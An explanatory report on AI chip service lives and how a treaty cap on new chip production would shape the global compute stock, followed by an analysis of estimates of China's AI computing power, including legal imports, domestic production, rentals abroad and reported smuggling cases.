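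Nvidia, too, has pointed to the market for used chips. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that buyers of used chips can't absorb as many as Nvidia now sells, especially as a better generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. Buyers also need power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have these are often trying to rent out their own old chips. Kshirsagar reports that the price of renting an H100 fell from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 in December 2025, when an A100 rented for $1.35 an hour.

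In Kshirsagar's view, these prices barely exceed operating costs. Electricity is only a small part of those costs. An H100 draws about 700 watts. If cooling and the rest of the server double that, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 14 cents an hour. The December rent was 15 times as much. Staff, buildings and networks cost money too, but rents would probably have to fall much further before an owner with spare power switched off a working H100. Owners have more reason to retire it where power is scarce and newer chips are available.

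Even if Burry's criticism is right about profits, negotiators may learn little from it about the stock of chips. Kshirsagar expects old chips to sell, but at lower prices than companies assume in their accounts. Low prices could make an inventory harder, because smaller organisations could then buy chips that had been in a few large data centres.

### How a production cap would lengthen service life

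Kshirsagar's case for short economic lives depends on a steady supply of better chips. A production cap would reduce that supply, so owners would have fewer replacements to buy and less reason to give up a working chip. The earlier example of a city that limits new car sales assumed that residents would keep scrapping 6,000 cars a year. They would probably repair some of those cars instead, and the total number of cars would fall more slowly or even rise. A forecast that used today's retirement rates could similarly underestimate the chip stock under a cap.

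Scarcity would make more repairs worthwhile. At $2.10 an hour, an H100 that customers rent 60% of the time earns about $11,000 a year before costs. If a cap doubled the rent, the same chip would earn about $22,000, and its owner could justify repairs that are too expensive today. Such a repair might involve a resistor on the circuit board, the part that was damaged in Titan's failures. Faulty memory in a modern chip would be harder to repair, because the manufacturer packages the memory together with the processor.

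A cap would also give owners more reason to keep spares. Meta already reserves standby GPUs so that a training job can continue after a failure. Owners could keep older chips for the same purpose, or strip parts from broken machines. Treaty drafters would have to decide whether replacement parts count towards the cap. If parts were exempt, a manufacturer could sell enough of them to rebuild chips that would otherwise have gone out of use. Counting them would give owners even more reason to salvage old parts.

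Partly broken chips would stay in use too. *Oobleck* (2025) proposes accelerators that keep working at reduced speed after a fault. In its simulation of a data centre with 10,000 processors over four years, if each fault halved a processor's speed, the owner would need to buy half as many replacements as with processors that stop at the first fault. The design is for future chips, and most of today's accelerators can't slow down in this way instead of stopping. But the spare memory rows in current GPUs already serve a similar purpose, and when chips are scarce an owner might accept a slower one that would be scrapped today.

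Gentler use could also extend chips' physical life. Titan's GPUs failed less often where they were cooler and less busy, and Shilov's unnamed architect recommended using chips less. Better cooling would help without reducing output much. The effect of scarcity on workload is harder to predict, because scarcity raises both the value of using a chip now and the value of preserving it for later. Some owners, especially those racing a rival, might run their chips harder.

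US export controls already limit China's supply of new AI chips. Alpine Macro's analysts called Chinese demand for AI chips "insatiable", even though the chips China can get are often several generations old. This fits the idea that old chips keep their value when new ones are hard to obtain. Unlike export controls, a worldwide agreement might also restrict training. That would reduce demand for chips, and rents might rise less or even fall.

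### Chips in storage

Published fleet studies follow chips that are running, so the evidence on how AI chips age in storage is mostly indirect. Heat and heavy use raised the failure rate on Titan, and a chip without power is exposed to neither, so storage probably slows ageing. Stored chips may still age, because the corrosion of Titan's resistors was a chemical reaction, and similar reactions can continue without electricity in damp or polluted air. An owner could reduce that risk with sealed packaging and dry, filtered air.

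Chips stored straight from the factory might also have undiscovered defects. On Delta, most of the serious memory errors appeared during testing, before normal operation began. An owner who stored chips without testing them would find the bad ones only after installing them. Storing extra chips would cover the losses and, judging from Delta's numbers, a small reserve would probably be enough.

Outdated software and missing equipment could be bigger problems for stored chips than ageing. The chips need compatible servers, networks and cooling, and the manufacturer may stop updating the software that runs them. A party that wanted chips for a rapid breakout would have to store or maintain this equipment and software too, and would probably need to switch on some of the machines occasionally to check them. Without a study of stored chips, though, inspectors would have little basis for assuming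 that a hidden reserve had become useless after five or even ten years.

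## What a cap on new chips does to the total over time

The number of working chips changes each year because manufacturers add new ones and some old ones fail or leave service:

**next year's stock = this year's stock − retirements + production**

If manufacturers make P chips every year and each chip lasts L years, the stock eventually settles at P × L. By then, all the chips from before the cap have retired, and the stock consists of the last L years of production. For example, if manufacturers make 100 chips a year and each lasts six years, the stock settles at 600 chips, because each year's 100 new chips replace 100 that retire.

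The starting stock affects the total only until the total settles at P × L, but that takes as long as the chips last.

### A worked example

Suppose a cap takes effect when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. Suppose also that the stock has tripled every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, and that every chip works for exactly six years. The results are illustrations, not forecasts, because growth has varied and chips fail at different ages.

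If the stock tripled in each of the last two years, it was 6.7 million a year ago. The other 13.3 million, or two-thirds of the total, is less than a year old. Another 4.4 million is between one and two years old, and only 11% is older. Actual sales fit this pattern fairly well. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of the total, although they omit Amazon, AMD and Huawei in those years.

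Because the stock is so young, even a complete halt in production would take years to shrink it much. Four years into the halt, 89% of the stock would still work, because only chips that were at least two years old when it began would have retired. After five years 67% would remain, and the rest would retire during the sixth year. The growth rate makes little difference. If the stock had grown 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for quarterly sales, 84% would remain after four years and 60% after five.

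The capacity in use would actually rise at first, as owners installed the chips they had bought but not yet switched on.

The sudden collapse in the sixth year comes from assuming that every chip lasts equally long. If 9% of the chips failed each year, the upper figure from Meta's Llama 3 training run, the stock would fall faster at first, to about 69% after four years and 62% after five. But 57% would still work after six years, when the fixed-life assumption leaves none, and 39% would still work after ten. Steady losses are probably closer to what would happen in a halt, when owners would retire few working chips. A government that treated six-year write-off periods as the real limit on chip life could overlook 11 million H100-equivalents.

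Freezing production at 13.3 million H100-equivalents a year would still allow the total stock to grow a great deal. It would rise to 33 million after one year, 46 million after two, 59 million after three, 71 million after four and 80 million after five. It would then stay at 80 million, which is six years of production (13.3 × 6) and four times the starting stock.

To hold the stock at 20 million in the long run, manufacturers could make only 3.3 million chips a year, a cut of 75%. The total would still climb to 31 million first, because hardly any chips would be retired in the first four years, and it would return to 20 million only in the sixth year. To keep the total at 20 million throughout, manufacturers could make only enough chips to replace those retired each year, which would be about 55,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, 1.5 million in the fourth and 13.3 million in the sixth.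 Factories would be almost idle for years and then have to return to their 2025 output, and this cycle would repeat every six years.

The table shows how much these results depend on service life.

| How long chips last | Stock left after a 4-year halt | Stock left after a 5-year halt | Final stock if production stays at 13.3 million a year | Yearly production for a long-run stock of 20 million | Cut in production |
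|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | none | none | 53 million | 5 million | 63% |
| 6 years | 89% | 67% | 80 million | 3.3 million | 75% |
| 8 years | 99% | 96% | 107 million | 2.5 million | 81% |
| 9% fail each year | 69% | 62% | 148 million | 1.8 million | 87% |

With four-year lives, the stock would fall to 89% after two years of a halt and 67% after three. In the last row, chips last 11 years on average, so the formula gives a much larger final stock. But the stock would take decades to get close to that level, and would be about 68 million after five years.

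Negotiators would have to set the cap without knowing how long chips will stay in use, and the cap itself would probably lead owners to keep them longer. If negotiators allowed 3.3 million new chips a year on the assumption that chips last six years, but owners kept them for eight, the stock would settle at nearly 27 million.

The date of the cap may matter even more. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, that year's production would be about 33 million H100-equivalents. If chips last six years, a cap at that level would lead to a stock of 200 million, compared with 80 million for a cap at the 2025 level.

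Growth may not stay that fast. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, predicts that shortages in the chip supply chain will slow it. Annual growth in capacity, measured in gigawatts of electrical power, falls in the forecast from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Slower growth would mean an older stock, and after six years of 1.25-fold growth, only about half the stock would remain four years into a halt. But the forecast also has the total rising from 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Half of that would still be six times the stock of early 2026, so waiting for growth to slow would not make it easier to limit the total with a cap.

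### What the existing stock can compute

During a halt, owners could keep using the chips they have. A rough estimate of a year's output takes three steps:

1. Multiply 20 million H100-equivalents by 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. This gives 2 × 10²² FLOP per second.
2. Assume that the chips average 40% of that speed, which leaves 8 × 10²¹.
3. Multiply by the 31.5 million seconds in a year to get about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

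Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The existing chip stock could do 500 times as much in a year. At that speed, it could match Grok 4's training run in about 17 hours and would take about two minutes to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Nobody could use the whole stock for a single training run, because the chips are spread across many owners and places, and much of their time goes to answering users' queries. But 1% of the stock could, in principle, train five models of Grok 4's size in a year.

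Training runs could also keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. A developer with a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents could continue that growth from Grok 4's level for almost three years before a single run would occupy all its chips for a year. The developer would reach that limit sooner because it would also need some chips to serve customers. Still, a complete halt in production might not restrict the largest training runs for some time unless the agreement also limited how owners use their chips.

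### Better algorithms

A fixed stock of chips can also produce more capable AI as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement at which the same result takes a third as many operations each year. If that rate continued through a five-year halt and 67% of the stock survived, the remaining chips could do work that would take about 160 times the original stock with the old algorithms.

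The threefold rate was in dispute in 2025, and it may be a poor guide to what would happen during a halt, partly because it averages steady progress with occasional leaps. In the same estimate, the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, accounts for a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of average progress. If most of the gains come from rare discoveries like this, algorithms could barely improve for several years and then suddenly improve a lot. Some methods may also help large training runs more than small ones, in which case a single rate would not apply to both.

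Total computing capability would probably keep growing after a halt on new chips, but how fast is harder to predict. If 9% of chips failed each year, algorithms would need to improve by only about 10% a year to offset the loss. If algorithms improved by 50% a year, far below the disputed estimate, the surviving chips could do nearly five times as much after five years as the whole stock could at the start. A halt might slow research by leaving researchers with fewer chips for experiments than they would otherwise have had, but they would still have most of the existing stock.

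A limit on clusters would also need regular tightening. Scher and colleagues point out that, at the threefold rate, the size at which inspectors must monitor a cluster would fall by two-thirds each year. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one within three years to give the same protection. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

### Replacing old chips

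Article VI(7) of the draft by Scher and colleagues lets an Executive Council limit the total number of AI chips made each year. Scher and colleagues don't set a figure themselves. The limits are supposed to leave room for replacing ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing a party from stockpiling chips that would speed up a breakout.

The council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. Either could therefore block a cap by rejecting the number. Without a council decision, production would stop only at factories where inspectors couldn't track the chips.

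Article VI(7) also leaves open whether the limit would count chips or computing capacity. Counting chips would let capacity grow as parties replaced old chips with faster ones. In Epoch AI's data, an Nvidia A100 counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, so if a party replaced a million A100s with a million H100s, its capacity would roughly triple. Replacing Google's TPU v4 chips one for one with TPUv7 chips would raise capacity about 16-fold.

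The computing power of the chips shipped can quickly outgrow their number. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled. The average TPU shipped was therefore about 20% faster. If a cap had held the number of chips constant, the same shift to faster models would still have raised the computing power shipped by about 20%.

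Limiting how much owners spend on chips would have a similar weakness, because AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI notes that flat spending can keep the stock growing for years. If that trend continued, a budget that initially buys 13.3 million H100-equivalents a year would buy about 50 million annually after five years. If chips last six years, the stock would reach 170 million by then, more than twice what it would be if production stayed at 13.3 million H100-equivalents a year.

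Article VIII of the draft would also restrict the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. If this worked, replacements would eventually stop adding capacity. But parties could still replace their old chips with the best existing designs, so capacity would keep growing until most of the old chips were gone. A replacement quota measured in H100-equivalents would prevent this growth but would not settle the disputes over memory and links between chips.

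A replacement quota also has to ensure that the old chips are destroyed. If a party received replacements for a sixth of its original stock each year but kept the old chips running, its stock would double in six years. Article V(7) of the draft offers a way to prevent this. It treats broken and surplus chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction, and bans the salvage or resale of their parts without permission. Article VI(7) doesn't require a destruction certificate before a party can replace a chip, but drafters could easily add that requirement.

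Even with certificates, a party with a warehouse of dead chips could cheat at the start by registering them as working, then destroy them under supervision and claim new ones. The baseline would therefore have to record which chips worked when the agreement began, and inspectors would need to test at least a sample.

The allowance for modest expansion would also add up. Scher and colleagues expect that their agreement may have to last for decades, and growth of 5% a year would double the stock in about 14 years.

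Under the draft, parties would normally get permission to sell chips to one another, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consent. Scher and colleagues justify the difference partly by saying that chips typically last "only a few years", while equipment can produce chips for much longer. That reasoning is weaker if most chips work for six years or more, as the evidence from Titan and Meta suggests. Equipment would still matter more in the long run, but a large purchase of chips could affect a country's breakout capacity for most of a decade.

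### Buying ahead of a cap

News of a coming cap would give buyers a reason to stock up. A chip bought before the deadline would gain value as new ones became scarce, and it could also give its owner a lasting advantage if quotas depended on existing holdings. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents, and only one buys another million before the cap. Under a rule that lets each party replace the chips it has, the country that bought more could keep twice as much capacity as the other for as long as the agreement lasted.

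The draft treaty gives parties 120 days after it takes effect to find and register their chips and move them to declared sites. Buyers would have much more warning than that, because governments would first have to negotiate and ratify the treaty. At the recent growth rate, the stock of chips would more than double during a year of negotiation even if nobody rushed to buy.

How much a rush would add depends on how quickly manufacturers could respond. Europe 2031 describes the supply chain as already running near capacity, so a few months' notice would mostly raise prices and send more chips to the richest or most determined buyers. With longer notice, manufacturers could make AI chips on some machines they now use for other chips, but they would be less likely to build new factories, since the cap would soon force those to close.

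Manufacturers could also stockpile chips before the deadline and sell them afterwards. A cap on sales would count these chips when they were sold, but a cap on production would not count them at all. Drafters could close this gap by including unsold chips in the baseline, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count them.

Negotiators could also base quotas on what each party held before the talks became public. Chips bought later would still add to the stock, but their owners would have no right to replace them. This would remove the lasting advantage of stocking up before the cap. It would require reliable records of past holdings, and a country that had started buying late would probably object that the chosen date preserved its rivals' lead.

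### The case for patience

An agreement could also leave the old chips alone, register every new one and wait. Supporters of this approach argue that new production will soon outweigh the existing stock and that the old chips will eventually wear out. Governments would avoid a difficult search for old chips and could focus at first on monitoring a small number of factories.

The table applies this idea to the same example of 20 million H100-equivalents with six-year lives. It assumes that all new chips are registered and no existing ones are.

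| Years after registration begins | Unregistered stock | Unregistered share if production grows 2.5-fold a year | Share if production stays at 13.3 million a year | Share if the cap is 3.3 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 million | 37% | 60% | 86% |
| 2 | 19.8 million | 14% | 43% | 75% |
| 4 | 17.8 million | 2% | 25% | 57% |
| 5 | 13.3 million | under 1% | 17% | 44% |
| 6 | none | none | none | none |

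Waiting raises the registered share of the chip stock most when there is no cap on new chips. With rapid growth, registered chips would make up 98% of the stock after four years, although production may not be able to grow that fast for so long. With a cap of 3.3 million new chips a year, more than half the stock would still be unregistered after four years. A complete halt would leave the unregistered share at 100% until the last old chip retired.

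The number of unregistered chips would be the same in every case. Nvidia's past sales show how a group of chips can shrink as a share of the total without disappearing. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to make up less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction. Their share falls because Nvidia sells so many newer chips, and it would fall even if every old chip still worked. Scher and colleagues worry about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so a lower share alone would do little to reassure them.

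The old chips would also take much longer to disappear than the table suggests. If 9% failed each year, 12.5 million H100-equivalents of the original 20 million would remain after five years, 7.8 million after ten and 3 million after twenty. At Titan's average failure rate of about 4%, almost 9 million would remain after twenty years. A party that stored its chips carefully might lose even fewer.

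Waiting out the old unregistered chips also depends on registering nearly every new one. If 1% of production escaped registration while output grew 2.5-fold a year, about 8.5 million new H100-equivalents would be unregistered within four years, nearly half as many as the old unregistered chips still in use. With production frozen at 13.3 million a year, the same leak would add only about half a million. Koopmanschap and Barten's fallback if tracking fails is to halt production. This would prevent further leaks, but also stop new registered chips from reducing the unregistered share.

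Governments could speed up the process by offering trade-ins. Under a tight cap, they could reserve some new chips for owners who handed in unregistered old ones, and waive the penalties for not declaring them. Many ordinary businesses would probably accept, since they would get a faster chip and the right to use it openly. A government keeping a secret reserve for a breakout would refuse, but inspectors would have fewer ordinary unregistered chips to search through.

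## Why national chip totals are uncertain

A cap on national holdings, or a quota for replacing old chips, requires a chip total for each country. Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power differ. Epoch AI has given figures of just over 5% and about 10%, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of large computing clusters, gives 15%.

Epoch AI's cluster data cover only the clusters that researchers could identify. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated the Chinese figures as a minimum, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about the others.

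### China's chips by channel

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tries to count every chip that China owns or can use. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The table shows its figures for each channel and a later estimate of smuggling from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

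| Channel | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggling, according to ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Smuggling, according to Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Estimates of legal imports have the narrowest range because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of the legally imported capacity comes from about 1.5 million H20s. Most of the uncertainty is about how many A100s Chinese buyers bought before the export controls of October 2022, because Nvidia sold the same model worldwide at the time.

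The figure leaves out the H200, a faster chip that the US government began to consider licensing for China case by case in January 2026. Shipments have been slow. HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, a summary of an AFP report, describes US approval hurdles and weak demand from Beijing.

Together, legal imports and Chinese production come to about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.1 million in Epoch AI's ownership data. Chips from smaller Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, account for about 200,000 of ChinaTalk's total, and Epoch AI's figure probably omits them.

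A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates the total from how much computing Chinese AI companies seem to need. It also arrives at about 2.8 million, and the two authors compared results only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but the second author calls his method less precise and accepts that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

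### How researchers estimate smuggling

Smugglers don't report their sales, so Epoch AI made two separate estimates of total chip smuggling into China, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains outside China and the other on sales inside China. Almost every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about diverted or missing chips. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of that capacity. Epoch AI then adjusted the total in two ways:

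1. It reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.
2. It scaled the result up to include diversion that journalists and investigators have missed.

Epoch AI's median estimate for diverted chips is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much diversion has been detected. The study's central assumption is 25%, but it allows for 10% to 80% (a note in the same study gives the upper end as 60%).

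Together, the median and a 25% rate imply that roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. The total would be about 165,000 if the true rate were 80%, and 1.3 million if it were 10%.

The evidence for any particular detection rate is weak. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on research into tax evasion, where about 25% is detected, and corporate fraud, where about 33% is. It expects a higher rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but chip smuggling may differ from tax evasion in ways that nobody has measured.

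More cases have emerged since Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. On 1 October US prosecutors announced charges against the owner of Earthmade Computer over servers worth more than $300 million. Epoch AI's list doesn't include this case. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* dates the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024, so it took about two years to become public.

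In November, the technology publication The Information alleged that a network of companies had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, more than all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Reuters could not independently verify this. New cases are expected at a 25% detection rate, so they don't by themselves show that 660,000 is too low. But if The Information's figure is right, one network moved about half as many chips as Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling.

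The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reselling these chips isn't illegal there, so reporters can find sellers. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Sales per seller are harder to establish. Epoch AI generally assumes between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, so 100 sellers could sell between about 20,000 and 1.2 million chips a year.

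Epoch AI also adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median estimate is then about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the first. The combined median is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either original range because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of the AI computing power in China.

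### How much the estimates agree

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024 in an earlier study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The table uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three sets of results.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
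| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI's model of sales inside China largely follows CNAS's method. All three rely heavily on the same newspaper investigations, so an error in that reporting could affect them all.

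Some of the difference comes from how ChinaTalk and Epoch AI convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converted them to a lower figure because about a third of the chips in CNAS's model are A100s, which are much slower than H100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does, which raises Epoch AI's total.

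A single case can also change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people over the diversion of servers made by Supermicro, an American company. They allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. Diario TI warns against confusing the two amounts.

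Epoch AI's list counts the full $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Its model assumes that between half and all of the servers were diverted, because the indictment alleges that most went to China, though the charges are unproven. At the same average price, the $510 million alone would represent about 29,000 H100-equivalents.

Direct documentary evidence covers far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in trade records from 2023 to 2025. It also found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips in Chinese government records covering about six months. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and it considers its figures almost certainly too low. Its findings are good evidence that the trade exists, but they can't confirm a total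 of several hundred thousand chips.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Trade records can help detect smuggling even when no one is caught. When one country exports goods to another, both usually record the shipment, and the two figures should be similar. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

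Epoch AI concludes that the records are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If those servers had the same mix and prices as the ones in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This figure shouldn't be added to the 660,000, because that estimate may already include many of the same chips.

Trade records can show a gap without any smuggling, because countries can classify the same goods differently and may not record goods in transit as exports. *How does semiconductor trade work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, found that domestic production and recorded imports explain only about half of the chips used in the United States. The figure covers all kinds of chips, many of which probably arrive inside finished products. Still, a sixfold difference in one category of goods on one route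 is hard to dismiss, especially when prosecutors have described shipments along the same route.

Seizures account for very little of the gap. Malaysian customs had linked one suspected network to seizures worth over $25 million by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion. Officials had not disclosed where the latest shipment was going.

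### Megaspeed's missing chips

Even one company's records can be hard to reconcile. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

A gap between imports and installed equipment could have causes other than smuggling. Some GPUs might have been in warehouses or in transit, and Megaspeed might have sold others legally. The import records and the catalogue might also cover different dates. Investigators would need serial numbers, resale contracts and delivery dates to determine whether any GPUs were smuggled.

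Epoch AI lists the missing GPUs as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that four-fifths were B200s, a fast Blackwell chip. If they had all been H100s, the figure would be 50,000. Epoch AI also includes in its model the possibility that none of the missing GPUs went to China.

Megaspeed has denied any wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws, including US export controls, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*, a Greek account of a later Reuters investigation. Reuters examined internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion in total.

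Exame's *Unidade da Alibaba aparece em acordos de US$ 13,3 bi* (2026) explains that the US$13.3 billion total includes overlapping transactions, customer deposits and loans. The total is nearly three times the value of the imports Bloomberg found, but that doesn't mean Megaspeed had three times as many chips. The records don't show that any equipment reached China.

Nvidia's sales records might not show where all of Megaspeed's chips came from. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal do-not-sell list in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported more Nvidia chips after that (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed may have got these chips in servers sold by other companies. One supplier, Aivres, an American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024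 and February 2026. Megaspeed was among the recipients, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*.

Nvidia disputes that large-scale smuggling takes place. According to HeadTopics, the company told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched". Nvidia also says it follows export controls, does not support diverted products and is cooperating with investigations in Congress.

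The US government has been investigating Megaspeed for suspected chip smuggling since 2024, and prosecutors have brought several cases against other suspected smugglers. On 23 November 2026 the government added seven companies to the Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. They included Megaspeed and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules. A listing reflects the government's view of a risk and doesn't establish how many chips a company diverted.

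### Huawei's output

China's own production is harder to estimate than its legal imports because Huawei, the largest producer, isn't a listed company. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025 is four times the US Commerce Department's estimate of 200,000. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a reported target of 400,000 for 2025 and reported output of 200,000 in 2024.

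The lowest of these figures add up to 400,000 chips over two years, while ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts 1.25 million. The difference is roughly 400,000 to 570,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chip models. If the low figures were right, China's total production would fall below the bottom of ChinaTalk's 90% range.

Part of the disagreement may be about where Huawei's chips come from. Blablová and Rahman report an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million dies for Huawei after export controls should have prevented it. The orders came through intermediaries, including the Chinese company Sophgo. TSMC says it has followed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

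An Ascend 910B uses one of these dies and a 910C uses two. The 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would require 1.9 million dies, which TSMC alone could have supplied. A count of chips made entirely in China would leave out those with TSMC dies. Adding TSMC's dies to ChinaTalk's production figure would count many of the same chips twice.

Counts can also differ because factories produce many defective dies. Blablová and Rahman report that more than half of the dies from SMIC, Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, are defective. An estimate based on the number of dies SMIC prints could therefore be more than twice the number it can sell. A working die also needs memory before it becomes a usable AI chip, so Huawei could have a reserve of dies that doesn't appear in counts of finished chips.

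These errors matter much less for the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Chips in one country, owners in another, users in a third

The largest channel in ChinaTalk's estimate is chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million.

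The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists and other public sources have reported. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting the chips bought by China and by companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting those used by leading American AI developers leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller owners lowers the total to 9 million.

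The 9 million is therefore the total available for anyone to rent, and Chinese companies would have to rent all of it to reach the upper bound. King thinks the real figure is probably near 670,000 if the public reports are accurate. Even that would increase the computing power available to China by more than 60%.

Public reports cover some large deals. In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, so 18 such deals would reach King's lower bound. These rentals were generally legal at the time. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* reports that the US government has since announced restrictions that also cover foreign data centres serving Chinese companies. Older estimates may therefore not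 show how much China can still rent.

Chinese companies seem able to use these distant chips for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk suggests that delays in sending data probably prevent such runs, but the heaviest traffic during training is between chips in the same data centre. Legal limits on moving Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than these delays.

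The same rented chip can be included in three countries' totals, depending on how chips are counted. ByteDance has a large joint project with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. If Oracle owns the chips, they would count toward the United States by ownership, Malaysia by location, and China by access, which is the method ChinaTalk uses. Adding up national figures based on different methods could therefore count the same chips more than once.

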